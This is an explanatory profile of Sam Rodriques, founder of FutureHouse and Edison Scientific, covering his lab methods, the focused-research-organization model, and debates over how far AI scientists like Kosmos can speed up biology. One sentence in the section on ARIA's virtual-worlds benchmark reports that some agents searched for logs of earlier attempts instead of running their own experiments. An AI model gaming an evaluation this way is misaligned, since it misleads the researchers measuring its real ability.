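# Sam Rodriques: his path to FutureHouse and his public case for AI scientists

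## From MIT neuroscience tools to FutureHouse

Sam Rodriques is a physicist and bioengineer who runs two organisations in San Francisco. He started FutureHouse, a nonprofit research lab, in 2023 with Andrew White, a computational chemist. In November 2025 they spun out a company, Edison Scientific, to develop and sell the lab's technology. Rodriques is chief executive of both, according to the Milken Institute's 2026 biography *Samuel Rodriques* and Edison Scientific's team page.

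Both organisations exist to build an AI scientist, a system that takes a research question and carries out several steps of the research itself, such as reading papers, forming hypotheses and analysing data. These systems are built on language models, which are AI models that are trained on text and can read, write and reason in ordinary language and in code. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps and uses tools such as search engines and code. FutureHouse introduced an AI scientist named Robin in 2025, and Edison has offered its successor, Kosmos, since November of that year.

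### Tools for studying the brain

Rodriques studied physics at Haverford College, then engineering and neuroscience at Cambridge, according to his directory profile on The Org, *Samuel G. Rodriques*. His first research was in quantum information theory, but he came to feel that physics had too few unsolved problems left. In *Can we automate science?*, a 2024 Freethink interview, he said biology has "such a rich supply of great mysteries that are still to be ..."

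Rodriques finished his doctorate at MIT in 2019. His degree was still in physics, but he worked in the lab of Ed Boyden, a neuroscientist whose group builds tools for observing and controlling the brain. Three of the methods he helped invent there show what kind of scientist he was before he turned to AI.

The best known is Slide-seq, a method of spatial transcriptomics, which means measuring which genes are active at each position in a piece of tissue. When a gene is active, the cell makes RNA copies of it, so counting RNA shows what a cell is doing. By the late 2010s biologists could do this for thousands of single cells at once, but the usual procedure began by breaking the tissue apart, and with that they lost track of where each cell had been. Rodriques, Robert Stickels and colleagues, working with Fei Chen and Evan Macosko at the Broad Institute, got the positions back in *Slide-seq*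 (*Science*, 2019). The procedure runs as follows:

1. The researchers make beads 10 micrometres (a hundredth of a millimetre) across. Each bead carries many copies of a DNA strand with two working parts: a barcode, which is a sequence particular to that bead, and a tail that sticks to messenger RNA.
2. They pack the beads in a single layer on a glass surface. The beads settle at random, so nobody yet knows which barcode lies where. The researchers read the barcodes in place under a microscope, using a chemistry that lights up each bead in a series of colours set by its DNA. This gives them a map.
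3. They lay a thin slice of frozen tissue on top. RNA passes out of the tissue and sticks to the beads directly underneath.
4. Enzymes copy the captured RNA into DNA that also contains the bead's barcode. The researchers remove the tissue and run the copies through a sequencing machine.
5. Every sequence now identifies both a gene and a bead. Looking up the bead on the map gives the place in the tissue that the RNA came from.

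The resolution is the width of a bead, 10 micrometres, which is close to the size of a single cell. A bead can overlap two cells, so the team used existing single-cell data to estimate which cell types had contributed to each bead's signal. In one experiment, they sampled mouse brain tissue at intervals after an injury. After three days, genes involved in cell division were active around the wound. After two weeks, activity had shifted towards genes involved in immune response and the development of glia, the brain's supporting cells. So the cells seem to multiply first and specialise later, and the method showed where in the tissue this was happening.

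Daniel Oran, Rodriques and colleagues described implosion fabrication, a way of making very small three-dimensional objects, in *3D nanofabrication by volumetric deposition and controlled shrinkage of patterned scaffolds* (*Science*, 2018). Boyden's lab had earlier learned to swell tissue inside a gel so that an ordinary microscope could resolve its details, and implosion fabrication reverses that process. A laser draws a pattern inside a swollen gel by fixing anchor molecules where the beam is focused. The researchers attach a material such as silver to the anchors, then shrink and dry the gel. Shrinking it tenfold in each direction reduces its volume a thousandfold and produces details tens of nanometres across. Because the gel holds everything in place, the parts of the object need not touch or support one another.

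Rodriques and colleagues also developed a way to tell when a cell made an RNA molecule, complementing Slide-seq, which shows where the molecule was. They published the method in *RNA timestamps identify the age of single molecules in RNA sequencing* (*Nature Biotechnology*, 2021). They added a tag to the RNA of interest that attracts an enzyme, which changes one RNA letter, adenosine, into another. These changes accumulate over time, so an RNA molecule with many of them is older than one with few. By combining many molecules made from the same gene, the team could tell to within about an hour when the gene had been active. Sequencing destroys the cell, however, so each cell can be measured only once.

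In January 2021 Rodriques became a group leader at the Francis Crick Institute, a biomedical research centre in London, where he ran the Applied Biotechnology Lab, again making tools. His official FutureHouse profile, *Sam Rodriques*, also lists gene therapy and brain mapping among the fields in which he has invented technologies. In a first-person biography for the Foresight Institute, also titled *Sam Rodriques*, he lists problems that interest him, including how to deliver a treatment to the right place in the body, how to control it once there, and how to develop new therapies ten times faster. According to The Org, the lab was due to close in March 2025, more than a year after he launched FutureHouse.

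### The focused research organization

Besides developing tools, Rodriques used the last chapter of his thesis to argue for new kinds of large research collaboration, according to MIT's *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (2025). In 2020 he and Adam Marblestone, who had also worked on ways of mapping the brain, turned the argument into a memo for American policymakers, *Focused Research Organizations to Accelerate Science, Technology, and Medicine*. Two years later they joined Tom Kalil, a former White House science adviser, and three others in a comment for *Nature*, "Unblock research bottlenecks with non-profit start-ups".

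They argue that a university lab is poorly suited to years of coordinated engineering because it is a small group of students and postdocs who each need papers of their own. A company can do the engineering but has to earn a return. Some projects therefore suit neither, especially tools and datasets that would help a whole field but that nobody could sell at a profit. For these projects, they propose the focused research organization (FRO), a nonprofit with a full-time team and a chief executive. An FRO works like a start-up towards set milestones for a fixed term.

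In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Automating Scientific Discovery, with Andrew White, Head of Science at Future House*, White said an FRO usually runs for five years on $20 million to $50 million. His examples included technology for mapping all the connections in a brain, and building up the documentation and support around Lean, a programming language for checking mathematical proofs. He credited Rodriques with being the first to write the idea down, and Rodriques says in his Foresight biography that he proposed the model. Marblestone did at least as much to spread it, since he and Kalil went on to help set up Convergent Research, the organisation that launches FROs.

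The fixed term and milestones give a funder some protection by limiting the commitment and making failure visible. They also require the founders to say in advance what the steps are, which is reasonable for a brain-mapping tool but was much less so for what Rodriques wanted to do next.

### Founding FutureHouse

Rodriques traces FutureHouse to two experiences from his doctorate at MIT. He told the university in 2025 that he left with the impression that science might already have all the information needed to explain how the brain works but still lack the explanation, because nobody has time to read the whole literature. Even someone who had read it all, he added, could not assemble it into a comprehensive theory. He also spent about six months of his doctorate at a desk, analysing data he had already collected. Better laboratory instruments would not solve either problem. If anything, instruments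 like Slide-seq make both worse, since they produce more data to analyse and more papers to read.

Language models determined the timing. Rodriques told Duoto, in *Meet the Humans Building AI Scientists* (March 2025), that shortly before ChatGPT's release he had begun sorting tasks into those that are easy for people and those that are easy for AI. After the release in November 2022, he saw a route to models that could produce scientific insights on their own. White, then a professor at the University of Rochester, had early access to GPT-4 as one of the outside experts OpenAI had asked to test it for dangers. He had found that the model made up chemistry when used alone and did far better when it could use chemistry software. This led to ChemCrow, an early agent that can plan and carry out chemical reactions.

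White calls FutureHouse "Sam Rodriguez's brainchild" but says he helped choose its subject. He says Rodriques had designed an organisation and was considering microscopy, sequencing or the brain as its topic, and that he suggested automating science. This is consistent with what Rodriques told Duoto if Rodriques had the question in mind some time before he decided to build an institution around it.

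FutureHouse dates its launch to September 2023 and announced itself publicly on 1 November. In *Announcing FutureHouse*, Rodriques (2023) gave it a ten-year mission to build "semi-autonomous AIs for scientific research". It would focus on biology and have an on-site wet lab (a laboratory where people or robots handle physical samples). White joined as head of science. Marblestone and Kalil, who co-wrote the *Nature* comment, joined the board, as did Tony Kulesa, who had worked with Rodriques on the project from the beginning.

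The money came mainly from Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. FutureHouse describes itself as "primarily funded" by him and mentions other supporters, but gives no sum. White said that he and Rodriques wanted to work at the scale of an FRO, roughly $20 million to $50 million over a few years, and that they had also raised grants and other donations. That range was a target for the whole organisation, not the size of Schmidt's gift. Rodriques wrote that Schmidt was giving them "extraordinary freedom to pursue big ideas".

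FutureHouse is a 501(c)(3), a US tax-exempt charity. Whether it is also an FRO depends on which part of the definition is essential. When Duoto suggested that it was not, Rodriques answered that FROs are nonprofits for projects too large for academia and impossible as a business, and that "in that sense, we are very much an FRO." He said that he and his co-authors had specified the five-year term, the set scale of funding and the milestones to make the model palatable to certain funders. FutureHouse dropped them because in 2023 nobody could say clearly what steps building an AI scientist would involve, or in what order.

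This is a fair defence, but without a term and milestones, outsiders have no agreed point at which to call the project a failure. FutureHouse's "Challenge Book", a list of tasks that an AI scientist should be able to do, was a partial substitute. The tasks ranged from designing the short DNA strands needed to copy a gene to explaining why one cell in a dataset did not group with the others. When Rodriques announced the organisation, AI systems could not do even the simplest of them.

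### Edison Scientific

The other half of his definition, that the work could not be done as a business, remained true for about two years. In the March 2025 interview with Duoto, Rodriques said FutureHouse operated as a nonprofit because its goal was to automate research and he did not want to "end up in a commercialization cycle" that would affect the quality of the technology. But he also expected demand to become so great that "you have to spin out a for-profit", and pointed out that universities do this all the time. White had similarly said on the podcast that the project might need more money after five years or might by then be ready to sell.

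FutureHouse opened its agents to the public on 1 May 2025. In *Announcing Edison Scientific*, Rodriques and White (2025) reported on 5 November that users had flooded them with requests for more capacity than they could provide, and that senior executives at six of the ten largest drug companies had approached them. Serving these customers requires payment systems, a sales operation and support staff. The founders thought this was a poor use of charitable money, and investors could provide more money faster. So part of the staff moved to the new company, Edison Scientific, and FutureHouse kept the basic research in biology.

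The two founders said they would run both organisations "for the time being", with strict controls against self-dealing and conflicts of interest. They did not describe the controls or say whether the charity owns a share of the company. Both points matter because donors paid for the early work and investors stand to profit from what it led to. The public platform also moved to Edison. In partial return, Edison promised a generous free tier, and by December academics and students were getting 650 credits a month, enough for three runs of Kosmos.

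On 18 December, Rodriques and White (2025) announced the company's $70 million seed round in *We Raised $70M to Accelerate Science*. Triatomic Capital, Spark Capital and an unnamed large American biotech investor led the round, and the smaller backers included the unnamed chief executives of several leading AI labs. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported the same lead investors, and Rachel Metz of Bloomberg put the company's value at $250 million. The company's stated aim had grown to "cures for all diseases by mid-century".

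Edison has since moved closer to the drug industry. It announced a partnership with the drug maker Incyte in May 2026 and another in June with Population Health Partners, the investment firm behind the obesity-drug company Metsera. Edison Scientific (2026) said that it and Population Health Partners would found new biotechnology companies and use Kosmos throughout, from choosing a drug candidate to preparing documents for regulators. Their first joint project concerns a drug candidate already in clinical trials. In 2023 Rodriques said that one advantage of being a nonprofit was that FutureHouse could stick to its long-term mission even if this led it away from "shorter-term, value-generating targets like drugs or industrial catalysts". FutureHouse still has that freedom, but its founders now also run a company whose investors will expect it to pursue such targets.

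## Why biology is slow and how much AI could speed it up

About a year before announcing FutureHouse, Rodriques published an essay, *Why is progress in biology so slow?*, mainly about research that leads to treatments. He divided the problem into speed, knowledge and talent. A 2022 New Savanna blog post, *Language Models and future progress in biology*, reprinted most of the section on knowledge. In that section, Rodriques explains why he wants AI to read the scientific literature and why he doubts what it would find there.

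The other two points recur in his later interviews. In *Where Is All the A.I.-Driven Scientific Progress?* (2025), an episode of the New York Times podcast Hard Fork, he said that researchers can cure an "astronomical" number of diseases in mice because they can simply run the experiments, whereas in humans everything is slow. On talent, he said that there is far more science to do than there are scientists to do it.

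### An unreliable literature

Rodriques found the biomedical literature too diverse to summarise, since every disease, gene, organism and cell type is a large problem of its own. He also called it "unreliable by commission", meaning that some results are false because trainees or professors desperate to publish made them up. Anyone who needs to be sure that an experiment works therefore has to repeat it.

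He thought the third fault, unreliability by omission, was the worst. Suppose a lab reports a general method for steering nanoparticles, which can carry drugs, to cells with a chosen receptor protein. The paper shows that the method works for two receptors, HER2 and EGFR, but doesn't mention the 20 others for which it failed. Both reported results are true, but a reader will think the method is general when it worked for only 2 of the 22 receptors tested.

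In his other example, a method works only when the relative humidity is above 50%, but the lab doesn't report this because nobody there noticed it. The paper misleads readers even though the lab was honest. Rodriques wrote that finding the real limits of a technique usually takes six months of working on it.

He expected language models to deal with the first fault within a few years at most, by giving every lab an expert on all of biology to consult. The other two would last longer. Until laboratories have "fully parameterized" automation, meaning roughly that machines control and record every condition of an experiment, he expected AI to be better at suggesting experiments and interpreting results than at drawing conclusions from existing papers. The nanoparticle paper gives a model the same two successes it gives a human reader, and a thousand more papers with the same kind of gap won't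 supply the missing failures.

This doesn't quite fit the impression he took from MIT that science might already have all the information it needs to explain the brain. His forecasts for medicine depend on how much new knowledge anyone can derive from published work and how useful a synthesis is when much of that work is wrong. The essay leaves both questions open.

### Reporting every analysis

Sometimes a researcher reports real data and leaves out no details, but analyses the data in a way that undermines the conclusion. Rodriques told Duoto that he expects this to be more common than fabrication, and he proposed a remedy.

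The problem concerns the p-value, the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. A researcher who tries 20 analyses and reports only the one that passes is "p-hacking". If there is no real effect, each analysis has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. If the analyses are also independent, the chance that all 20 find nothing is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, which leaves a 64% chance of at least one false positive. With 100 analyses, that chance is above 99%.

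Rodriques would have agents run 100 analyses and report the whole distribution of p-values. If the tests are independent and there is no real effect, the values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about five fall below 0.05 and about fifty below 0.5. A real effect pushes them towards zero. A reader who sees sixty values below 0.05 can judge whether the effect is real much better than one who sees only the smallest value.

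He added that the distribution is more informative if one knows how correlated the tests are. A hundred analyses of the same data are not independent. In the extreme case, they are all the same test, and one fluke puts all 100 below 0.05. An agent could check for this. When comparing treated and untreated samples, it could shuffle the labels at random, which removes any real effect, and rerun all 100 analyses. Repeating this a thousand times would show how often chance alone produces such a lopsided distribution. Statisticians already do similar work, called multiverse analysis, but it is tedious, and agents could make it routine.

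Rodriques said that with analysis at this scale p-hacking is "no longer an issue", which is too strong. If a lab processed all the treated samples on Monday and all the untreated ones on Tuesday, any difference between the two days would show up in every analysis, and the shuffling would make it look more convincing. Unrecorded differences in humidity could do the same. Someone also has to choose the 100 analyses, and a lab could still run five experiments and publish the distribution from the best one. Invented data would pass too, and Rodriques accepts that an AI would find it as hard to detect as a person does.

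He also suggested giving an agent published papers and asking it to reproduce their analyses, which requires the data. *Could AI slow science?* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, cites a survey of 1,800 biomedical papers whose authors had promised to share their data and code; 93% did not. An agent can't get that data unless journals and funders enforce the promise.

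### Ten years or thirty

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has made the most detailed case for very fast progress. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicted that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10. He counts those 5 to 10 years from the arrival of "powerful AI", which he describes as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and thought might come as early as 2026.

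Amodei envisions a virtual biologist that designs experiments, runs them through robots or human assistants, and invents new methods, rather than an AI that only analyses data. He estimates that more than half of the progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a tool for measuring or altering living things. His examples from neuroscience include expansion microscopy, the tissue-swelling technique from Boyden's lab.

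He thinks more intelligence could make such discoveries at least ten times as frequent. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many also came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Since many discoveries don't depend on one another, AI could pursue them in parallel. Amodei doubts that it could deliver a century of progress in one year, because some experiments have to follow others and each takes time.

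Rodriques thinks clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect the benefit. Regulators approved mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months. He argues that if other drugs worked as well as those vaccines, a year from start to finish would be realistic, and researchers could make several attempts in a decade.

Rodriques thinks this underrates everything that happens after someone has the idea. When Hard Fork's hosts asked him about AI leaders who expect to cure all or most diseases within a decade or two, he replied that "a decade is crazy", though he found 30 years very plausible. Even if a drug that completely halted ageing existed today, nobody would know for five to ten years that it worked, because people between 25 and 65 don't age visibly from one year to the next.

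Even without regulation, he said, a company has to make enough of the drug at a purity fit for humans, build relationships with doctors, find willing patients, give them the drug and wait. Rare diseases may have few patients. He doubted that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, closely understands what it takes to scale up drug manufacturing, but he did not accuse the AI leaders of bad faith.

His other argument, which goes back to the 2022 essay, is that AI will find what existing information already implies, but for some diseases that information is missing. He expects that even "infinite intelligence" could not work out a cure for Alzheimer's from what is now known and would need experiments. *Levers for Biological Progress*, Asimov Press' reply to Amodei, similarly questions whether biology has enough high-quality data to make full use of a superintelligence.

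The two men's views are closer than the word "crazy" suggests. Amodei forecast up to a century's worth of progress, which need not include a cure for every disease, and his timeline starts only when the AI system arrives, which may not be soon. Rodriques is also optimistic, since Edison's mid-century target for curing all diseases was only about 24 years away. They mainly disagree about how much intelligence can shorten the physical steps.

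### What faster thinking saves

The geneticist Ran Blekhman thinks the physical steps are only part of the delay. In his 2026 essay *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, he quotes Rodriques among the people whose expectations he disputes. A successful grant application takes 12 to 18 months from submission to award. Ethics boards have to approve work on people and animals, and universities' lawyers have to agree on who may use which data. Breeding mice with the right genes takes many months, and some must then grow old before they develop the disease being studied. Peer review can add years. Blekhman writes that AI currently improves almost none of this, so he wants funders, universities and journals to change their procedures.

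He supports the argument with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a system gains when one part of it gets faster. If a fraction *p* of a project's time goes on a task, and that task becomes *s* times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If reading and forming hypotheses take five weeks of a 100-week project, making them 100 times faster would cut them to about eight hours, but the project would still take a little over 95 weeks. Even doing them instantly would save only 5% of the total time.

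The 5% is Blekhman's illustration, and the true share varies. If Rodriques's doctorate lasted five years, his six months of data analysis were a tenth of it, and removing them would have made him about 11% faster. AI would have to cut the time a project takes by 90% to produce a tenfold gain of the kind Amodei predicts.

Some of the other delays can also be shortened. Blekhman describes Capable, a San Francisco start-up that says it can go from AI-led drug design to experimental data in 24 hours. AI drug design is only one of the six parts of its platform. Much of the gain came from having its own animal facility, protocols approved in advance and veterinarians on standby. This supports Blekhman's point that AI was not the main constraint, but it also shows that a company with money and a reason to hurry can remove months of delay that a university might take for granted.

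Amdahl's law also applies to how long one project takes, whereas Amodei is counting discoveries across a field. Ten projects run in parallel produce ten times as much as one, even if none finishes sooner. They also need ten times as many mice, technicians and patients, which cost ten times as much unless AI makes them cheaper.

The economist Benjamin Jones takes some account of this in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), which models research as many tasks that depend on one another and lets a lab move its budget between them. In his central example, machines of all kinds make up a third of research spending, and making them infinitely productive multiplies the rate of progress by 2.25. A factor of 1.5 comes from machines no longer holding up the other tasks, and another 1.5 comes from moving the money once spent on them to the slower tasks.

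If AI can do only half of the machines' work, because the rest needs equipment such as microscopes and centrifuges, the gain drops to 1.44 times. The gain is larger if AI also takes over work that people now do. With infinitely capable machines, automating a quarter of the human tasks makes progress four times as fast, automating about half makes it ten times as fast, and automating 90% makes it 225 times as fast.

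Jones bases the strength of the bottlenecks in his model on earlier estimates across hundreds of fields, although those estimates came from differences between research teams, not machines. The model probably overstates how much moving money to slow tasks would speed up medicine. Money helps when a second technician can share the work, but it can't make a mouse age faster. Jones expects fields that rely heavily on experiments, such as drug development, to speed up much less than mathematics or software.

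### Choosing better experiments

Rodriques agrees that clinical trials are the final bottleneck, but he argues that companies can run better ones if AI can bring together what is already known. Trials can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and he told Hard Fork that you are "off your rocker" if you think companies plan them all optimally.

The potential gain is much larger than 5%. Only about one in ten drugs that enter clinical trials succeeds. If better choices of candidates raised that rate to 15%, trials would take just as long, but the same number of candidates would yield 50% more successful drugs. At the limit, an AI that never chose a bad candidate would increase the yield tenfold, which happens to be Amodei's figure. The cost per successful drug would fall by less, because many failures end before the largest and most expensive trials, which every successful drug has to go through.

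The 15% is only an illustration. Finding out whether AI achieves anything like it will take years, since the trials have to finish first.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI could slow scientific progress. The number of scientific papers published each year grew about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress, by the measures they review, stayed level or slowed. They compare pushing for more output to adding lanes to a highway when the delay is at a toll booth. Scientists can read only so many papers, and as the number grows they tend to rely on work that is already famous and miss new ideas. AI makes papers easier to produce. It also lets people use methods they don't understand well enough to check, and errors from older forms of machine learning had already affected more than 600 papers across 30 fields.

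If they are right, AI will add to the unreliable literature that Rodriques complained about, and companies will choose drug candidates based on worse evidence. If the success rate fell from 10% to 8%, companies would need an average of 12.5 candidates for each success instead of 10.

Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence is mixed. They admit that every measure of progress has flaws, and by one of them AlphaFold, the protein-structure system that won its creators a Nobel Prize, is not a disruptive advance. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that their essay is about AI like that of July 2025, while the AI leaders are talking about much more capable systems. Narayanan and Kapoor also say AI could help by finding errors in papers and code, if institutions rewarded people for doing so.

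Some evidence supports the worry about famous topics. Research discussed in Programmable Mutter's *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* found that scientists who use AI publish more, receive more citations and win promotion sooner, but their work covers a narrower range of questions. These are correlations, so AI may not be the cause. Rodriques takes the risk seriously. He values first-year graduate students partly because they try things no expert would. When asked on Hard Fork whether AI would preserve such accidents, he said nobody knows yet, but guessed that it would, since AI makes mistakes too.

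### Trials without the wait

Osteoporosis, the loss of bone that mainly affects women after the menopause, is a useful test of both men's hopes, because researchers can already choose drug candidates for it unusually well. Rats whose ovaries have been removed lose bone much as patients do, and their response to a drug predicts how patients will respond. According to Teslo's 2026 essay *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, about 84% of osteoporosis drugs that reach the last stage of trials succeed there, compared with 58% of drugs in general. Yet only two osteoporosis candidates are now in late-stage development.

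The trials deter companies because fractures are infrequent even among people at high risk, so a company has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, at a cost of $500 million to $1 billion. Ruxandra Teslo, who works on clinical trial reform, concludes that Amodei confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Amodei would presumably answer that a small trial could be enough to prove a very effective drug works, but researchers would still have to wait for enough fractures in the comparison group.

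Biomarkers could remove much of this wait. A biomarker is a measurable feature of the body, such as bone density, that may predict an outcome before it happens. Rodriques told Hard Fork that AI might find ways to measure progress without full clinical trials, perhaps by using biomarkers. "That's one way that I could be wrong," he said, and in that case there might be cures for all diseases in ten years after all.

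Cancer research suggests how much this could matter. US regulators accept early measures of this kind in about 92% of approvals for blood cancers, but in only about half of those for solid tumours. A 2015 study cited by Teslo found that blood cancers attracted 112% more private research investment, and attributed the difference to shorter trials.

However, getting a biomarker accepted is slow. It took 12 years for bone density in osteoporosis. Teslo blames scattered trial data, a lack of funding for work that benefits every company equally, and an opaque approval process. AI could help analyse the data once someone had gathered them. Ageing is harder because nobody has yet shown that a drug slows it in humans, so there is no successful trial to check a biomarker against. The first drug that slows ageing might still need the long trial that Rodriques described.

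## What Rodriques says it takes to build an AI scientist

Rodriques told Hard Fork that AI is "about building models", and he thinks it can model either the natural world or the process of doing science. He built FutureHouse around this difference. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins can't by itself weigh rival explanations of a disease, which is necessary for choosing a better experiment.

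### Modelling nature and modelling science

Models of the natural world learn from measurements. AlphaFold, for example, learned from known protein structures to predict new ones. A model of the scientific process has to do a researcher's work, including reading papers, proposing an explanation, choosing an analysis and interpreting the result. Rodriques thinks language models start with an advantage at this work because people put their thoughts into words, so a system that models their words also learns to "think like a human in some sense".

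"Natural language is the real language of science," Rodriques told MIT. He said that models trained on DNA or proteins are powerful, but that discoveries aren't represented in DNA or proteins, and that natural language is the only way people know to express a hypothesis.

He also argues that language models can search where older methods fail. Suppose a lab wants the best concentrations of two nutrients for growing cells. Every possible experiment is a point on a grid, and neighbouring points usually give similar results. Bayesian optimisation, a standard method, uses the tested points to predict results at the others, estimates how uncertain each prediction is, and picks the most promising point to test next. Nobody can draw such a grid for the possible causes of Alzheimer's disease. Rodriques calls sets of possibilities like this "poorly structured spaces", and he told Duoto that the revolution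 will come from applying AI to them.

In 2024 Rodriques told Freethink that language models weren't yet good at coming up with ideas, but would overtake people because they can test so many. He guessed that a model producing 100,000 ideas might have hit on Einstein's idea that light has the same speed for every observer, and could then have analysed them all and picked it out. By March 2025 he was calling language models "exceptionally good" at generating hypotheses.

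Picking out the right idea is the harder part. A model that rejected 99% of about 100,000 wrong ideas would still leave about 1,000. Rodriques says a scientist typically spends $5,000 to $10,000 gathering data from an experiment, so testing them all would cost $5 million to $10 million. He agrees that experiments have to check the model's ideas, because a model trained on its own nonsense would probably stop working.

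Rodriques's claim about language is too strong as he states it. His own Slide-seq produces maps of gene activity, and a protein structure is a discovery even if nobody describes it in words. But his argument holds for interpreting these results, because someone still has to say what the map or structure means for a disease.

### The case for modelling nature

Rodriques also admires the other approach. When Hard Fork asked what excited him most about models of the natural world, he chose generative models, which produce new proteins or antibodies with the properties a scientist asks for. He listed two examples, along with agents, as his top three AI-driven advances of 2025. Companies such as Chai Discovery and Nabla designed antibodies from scratch, and the Arc Institute designed a complete bacteriophage, a virus that infects bacteria. He was less enthusiastic about "virtual cells", because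 the existing models cover something much narrower than a cell.

Generative design is attractive because it produces the molecule itself. If an AI scientist concludes that blocking a certain protein would treat a disease, somebody still has to find a drug that blocks it. A lab can also check fairly quickly whether a designed antibody binds to its target, whereas a hypothesis about the cause of a disease may take years to test.

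The two approaches now overlap. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a test in which Claude, a general language model, ran a project to design proteins that bind to 15 targets and succeeded with 14. Between 22% and 35% of its individual designs worked, compared with a typical 10–15%. But according to Abdullahi, in *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*, Claude was given a long protocol and existing specialist design programs. Those programs, which are models of nature, did much of the designing.

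In *What is an AI Scientist?*, FutureHouse describes the four layers it expects. A human chooses a large goal, such as understanding the brain. Below the human, the AI scientist forms hypotheses, updates its picture of the problem and directs assistants for particular jobs, such as literature search. The assistants use tools such as AlphaFold. The page also gives White's strict definition, a system that takes a general direction and returns experimental results, an analysis and a paper that could pass peer review. FutureHouse says no system, including its own, fully meets it.

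### Data, records and benchmarks

Rodriques told Duoto that getting the models to reason had been surprisingly easy, and that building the infrastructure around the agents and giving them access to data was harder. White gave the example of PaperQA, FutureHouse's agent for searching the literature, which in January 2023 was about half as good as people. Its performance almost doubled after a year's work on extracting text from papers and finding open-access copies, with no breakthrough in the algorithm.

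Anthropic similarly found that Claude, GPT, Edison's agent and another biology agent, Biomni, all retrieved records from genetic databases unreliably. Giving them a fixed retrieval tool brought accuracy close to 100%. A retrieval error such as taking coordinates from the wrong version of a genome can invalidate every later step.

Rodriques also wants records of how people do science, including recordings of how they talk about it. He considers these crucial for a human-level AI scientist and says that almost none exist. A published paper reports the analysis that worked, but recordings of lab conversations might explain why the researchers dropped others.

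Measuring progress is another problem. Rodriques thinks AI companies like mathematics partly because their staff grew up with it, but also because a proof is either right or wrong and there is always more to prove. By contrast, the real test of an antibody is approval for use in people, which may take another five years. FutureHouse made do with LitQA, a set of about 250 hard questions about the scientific literature. Biologists with doctorates scored about 67% and FutureHouse's models reached 90%, but White himself compared the questions to trivia.

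In *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, Rowstron and Chadha (2026) avoided the difficulty by testing models on invented science. Both work at ARIA, a British agency that funds ambitious research. They built five virtual worlds, each with about five hidden laws unlike those on Earth. A model can't remember the answers, so it has to experiment. GPT-5.5 found all five laws of the chemistry world, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. Neither model found more than three laws in the ecology, physics or genetics world.

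The scoring is generous because it takes the best of three runs and doesn't penalise false laws, so a model that guesses freely can do as well as a careful one. In early runs, some agents looked for the logs of previous attempts instead of doing their own experiments, so the team had to isolate each run. Still, the test comes closer to measuring discovery than a quiz does.

### How Kosmos keeps track of a long task

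Agents given a long task tend to forget what they are doing. Rodriques calls the structured world model the key insight in Kosmos, because it keeps hundreds of agents working towards one goal. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, describe the original version, which worked like this:

1. A scientist supplies a research objective and a dataset.
2. Kosmos starts up to ten tasks in parallel. Some agents search the literature, while others write and run code to analyse the data.
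3. Kosmos adds a summary of each result to the world model, a shared record of what the agents have learned.
4. It consults this record to choose the next tasks, and the cycle begins again.
5. When Kosmos judges that it has met the objective, it writes three or four reports. Each statement in them cites a paper or the code behind it.

A Kosmos run lasts up to 12 hours. On average, it includes 166 data-analysis tasks, totaling 42,000 lines of code, and 36 literature searches, covering 1,500 papers. One agent can easily handle a single analysis of about 250 lines or a search of about 40 papers, but combining the results is difficult. In a run on chilled mouse brains, for instance, the data analysis suggested that cells were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA, a literature search found that this saves energy in the cold, and Kosmos then tested a rival explanation.

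Robin, the earlier system, shared much less information between its agents and wrote about a tenth as much code. Mitchener and colleagues say Kosmos can run for eight times as many cycles as existing systems. These comparisons don't isolate the world model's effect, since the systems differ in other ways, including their purpose. If one agent misreads a result and its summary goes into the shared record, later agents may also build on the mistake.

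### Specialised systems and general models

Edison has since replaced much of this design. White, Skarlinski and colleagues (2026) explain in *How We Built Kosmos* that the original version sent each task to an agent with its own hand-made tools, an approach they adopted when language models couldn't write code. Now that the models write it well, Kosmos has essentially one tool, the ability to run code, and scientists can chat with it while it works. The old version was also hard to restrain. When asked whether someone could take two tablets of the allergy drug Claritin in a day, it built a complex model of how the body processes the drug.

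Edison kept the world model, although White and colleagues now describe it as the agent's predictions of how experiments will turn out, which is more than a shared record. It also still maintains a large library of scientific software for Kosmos to call. So the change is stronger evidence against hand-made tools for each agent than against specialised software in general.

Rowstron and Chadha studied a similar question with Albert, the system they used in the virtual worlds. Albert has separate agents for proposing hypotheses, choosing among them and carrying out experiments. Its task this time was to find a good alloy by setting 40 quantities, each between 0 and 1. Measurements were noisy, and every experiment after the first 15 reduced the score. They compared four versions of Albert. One could use only the simulated instruments, and the others could also write code, carry over general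 lessons from earlier attempts, or do both. Each of four models made 50 attempts with each version.

ARIA's *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026) reports that the additions brought "almost no automatic benefit". Some results differed widely from the average. With code, Gemini 3.1 found the best materials on average, but it used about 159 experiments, compared with about 35 for GPT-5.4, and its programs often ran out of time. GPT-5.4 wrote smaller programs, and when it also had memory, it needed only about 22 experiments. Code helped when a model judged sensibly how much computation to use on the problem.

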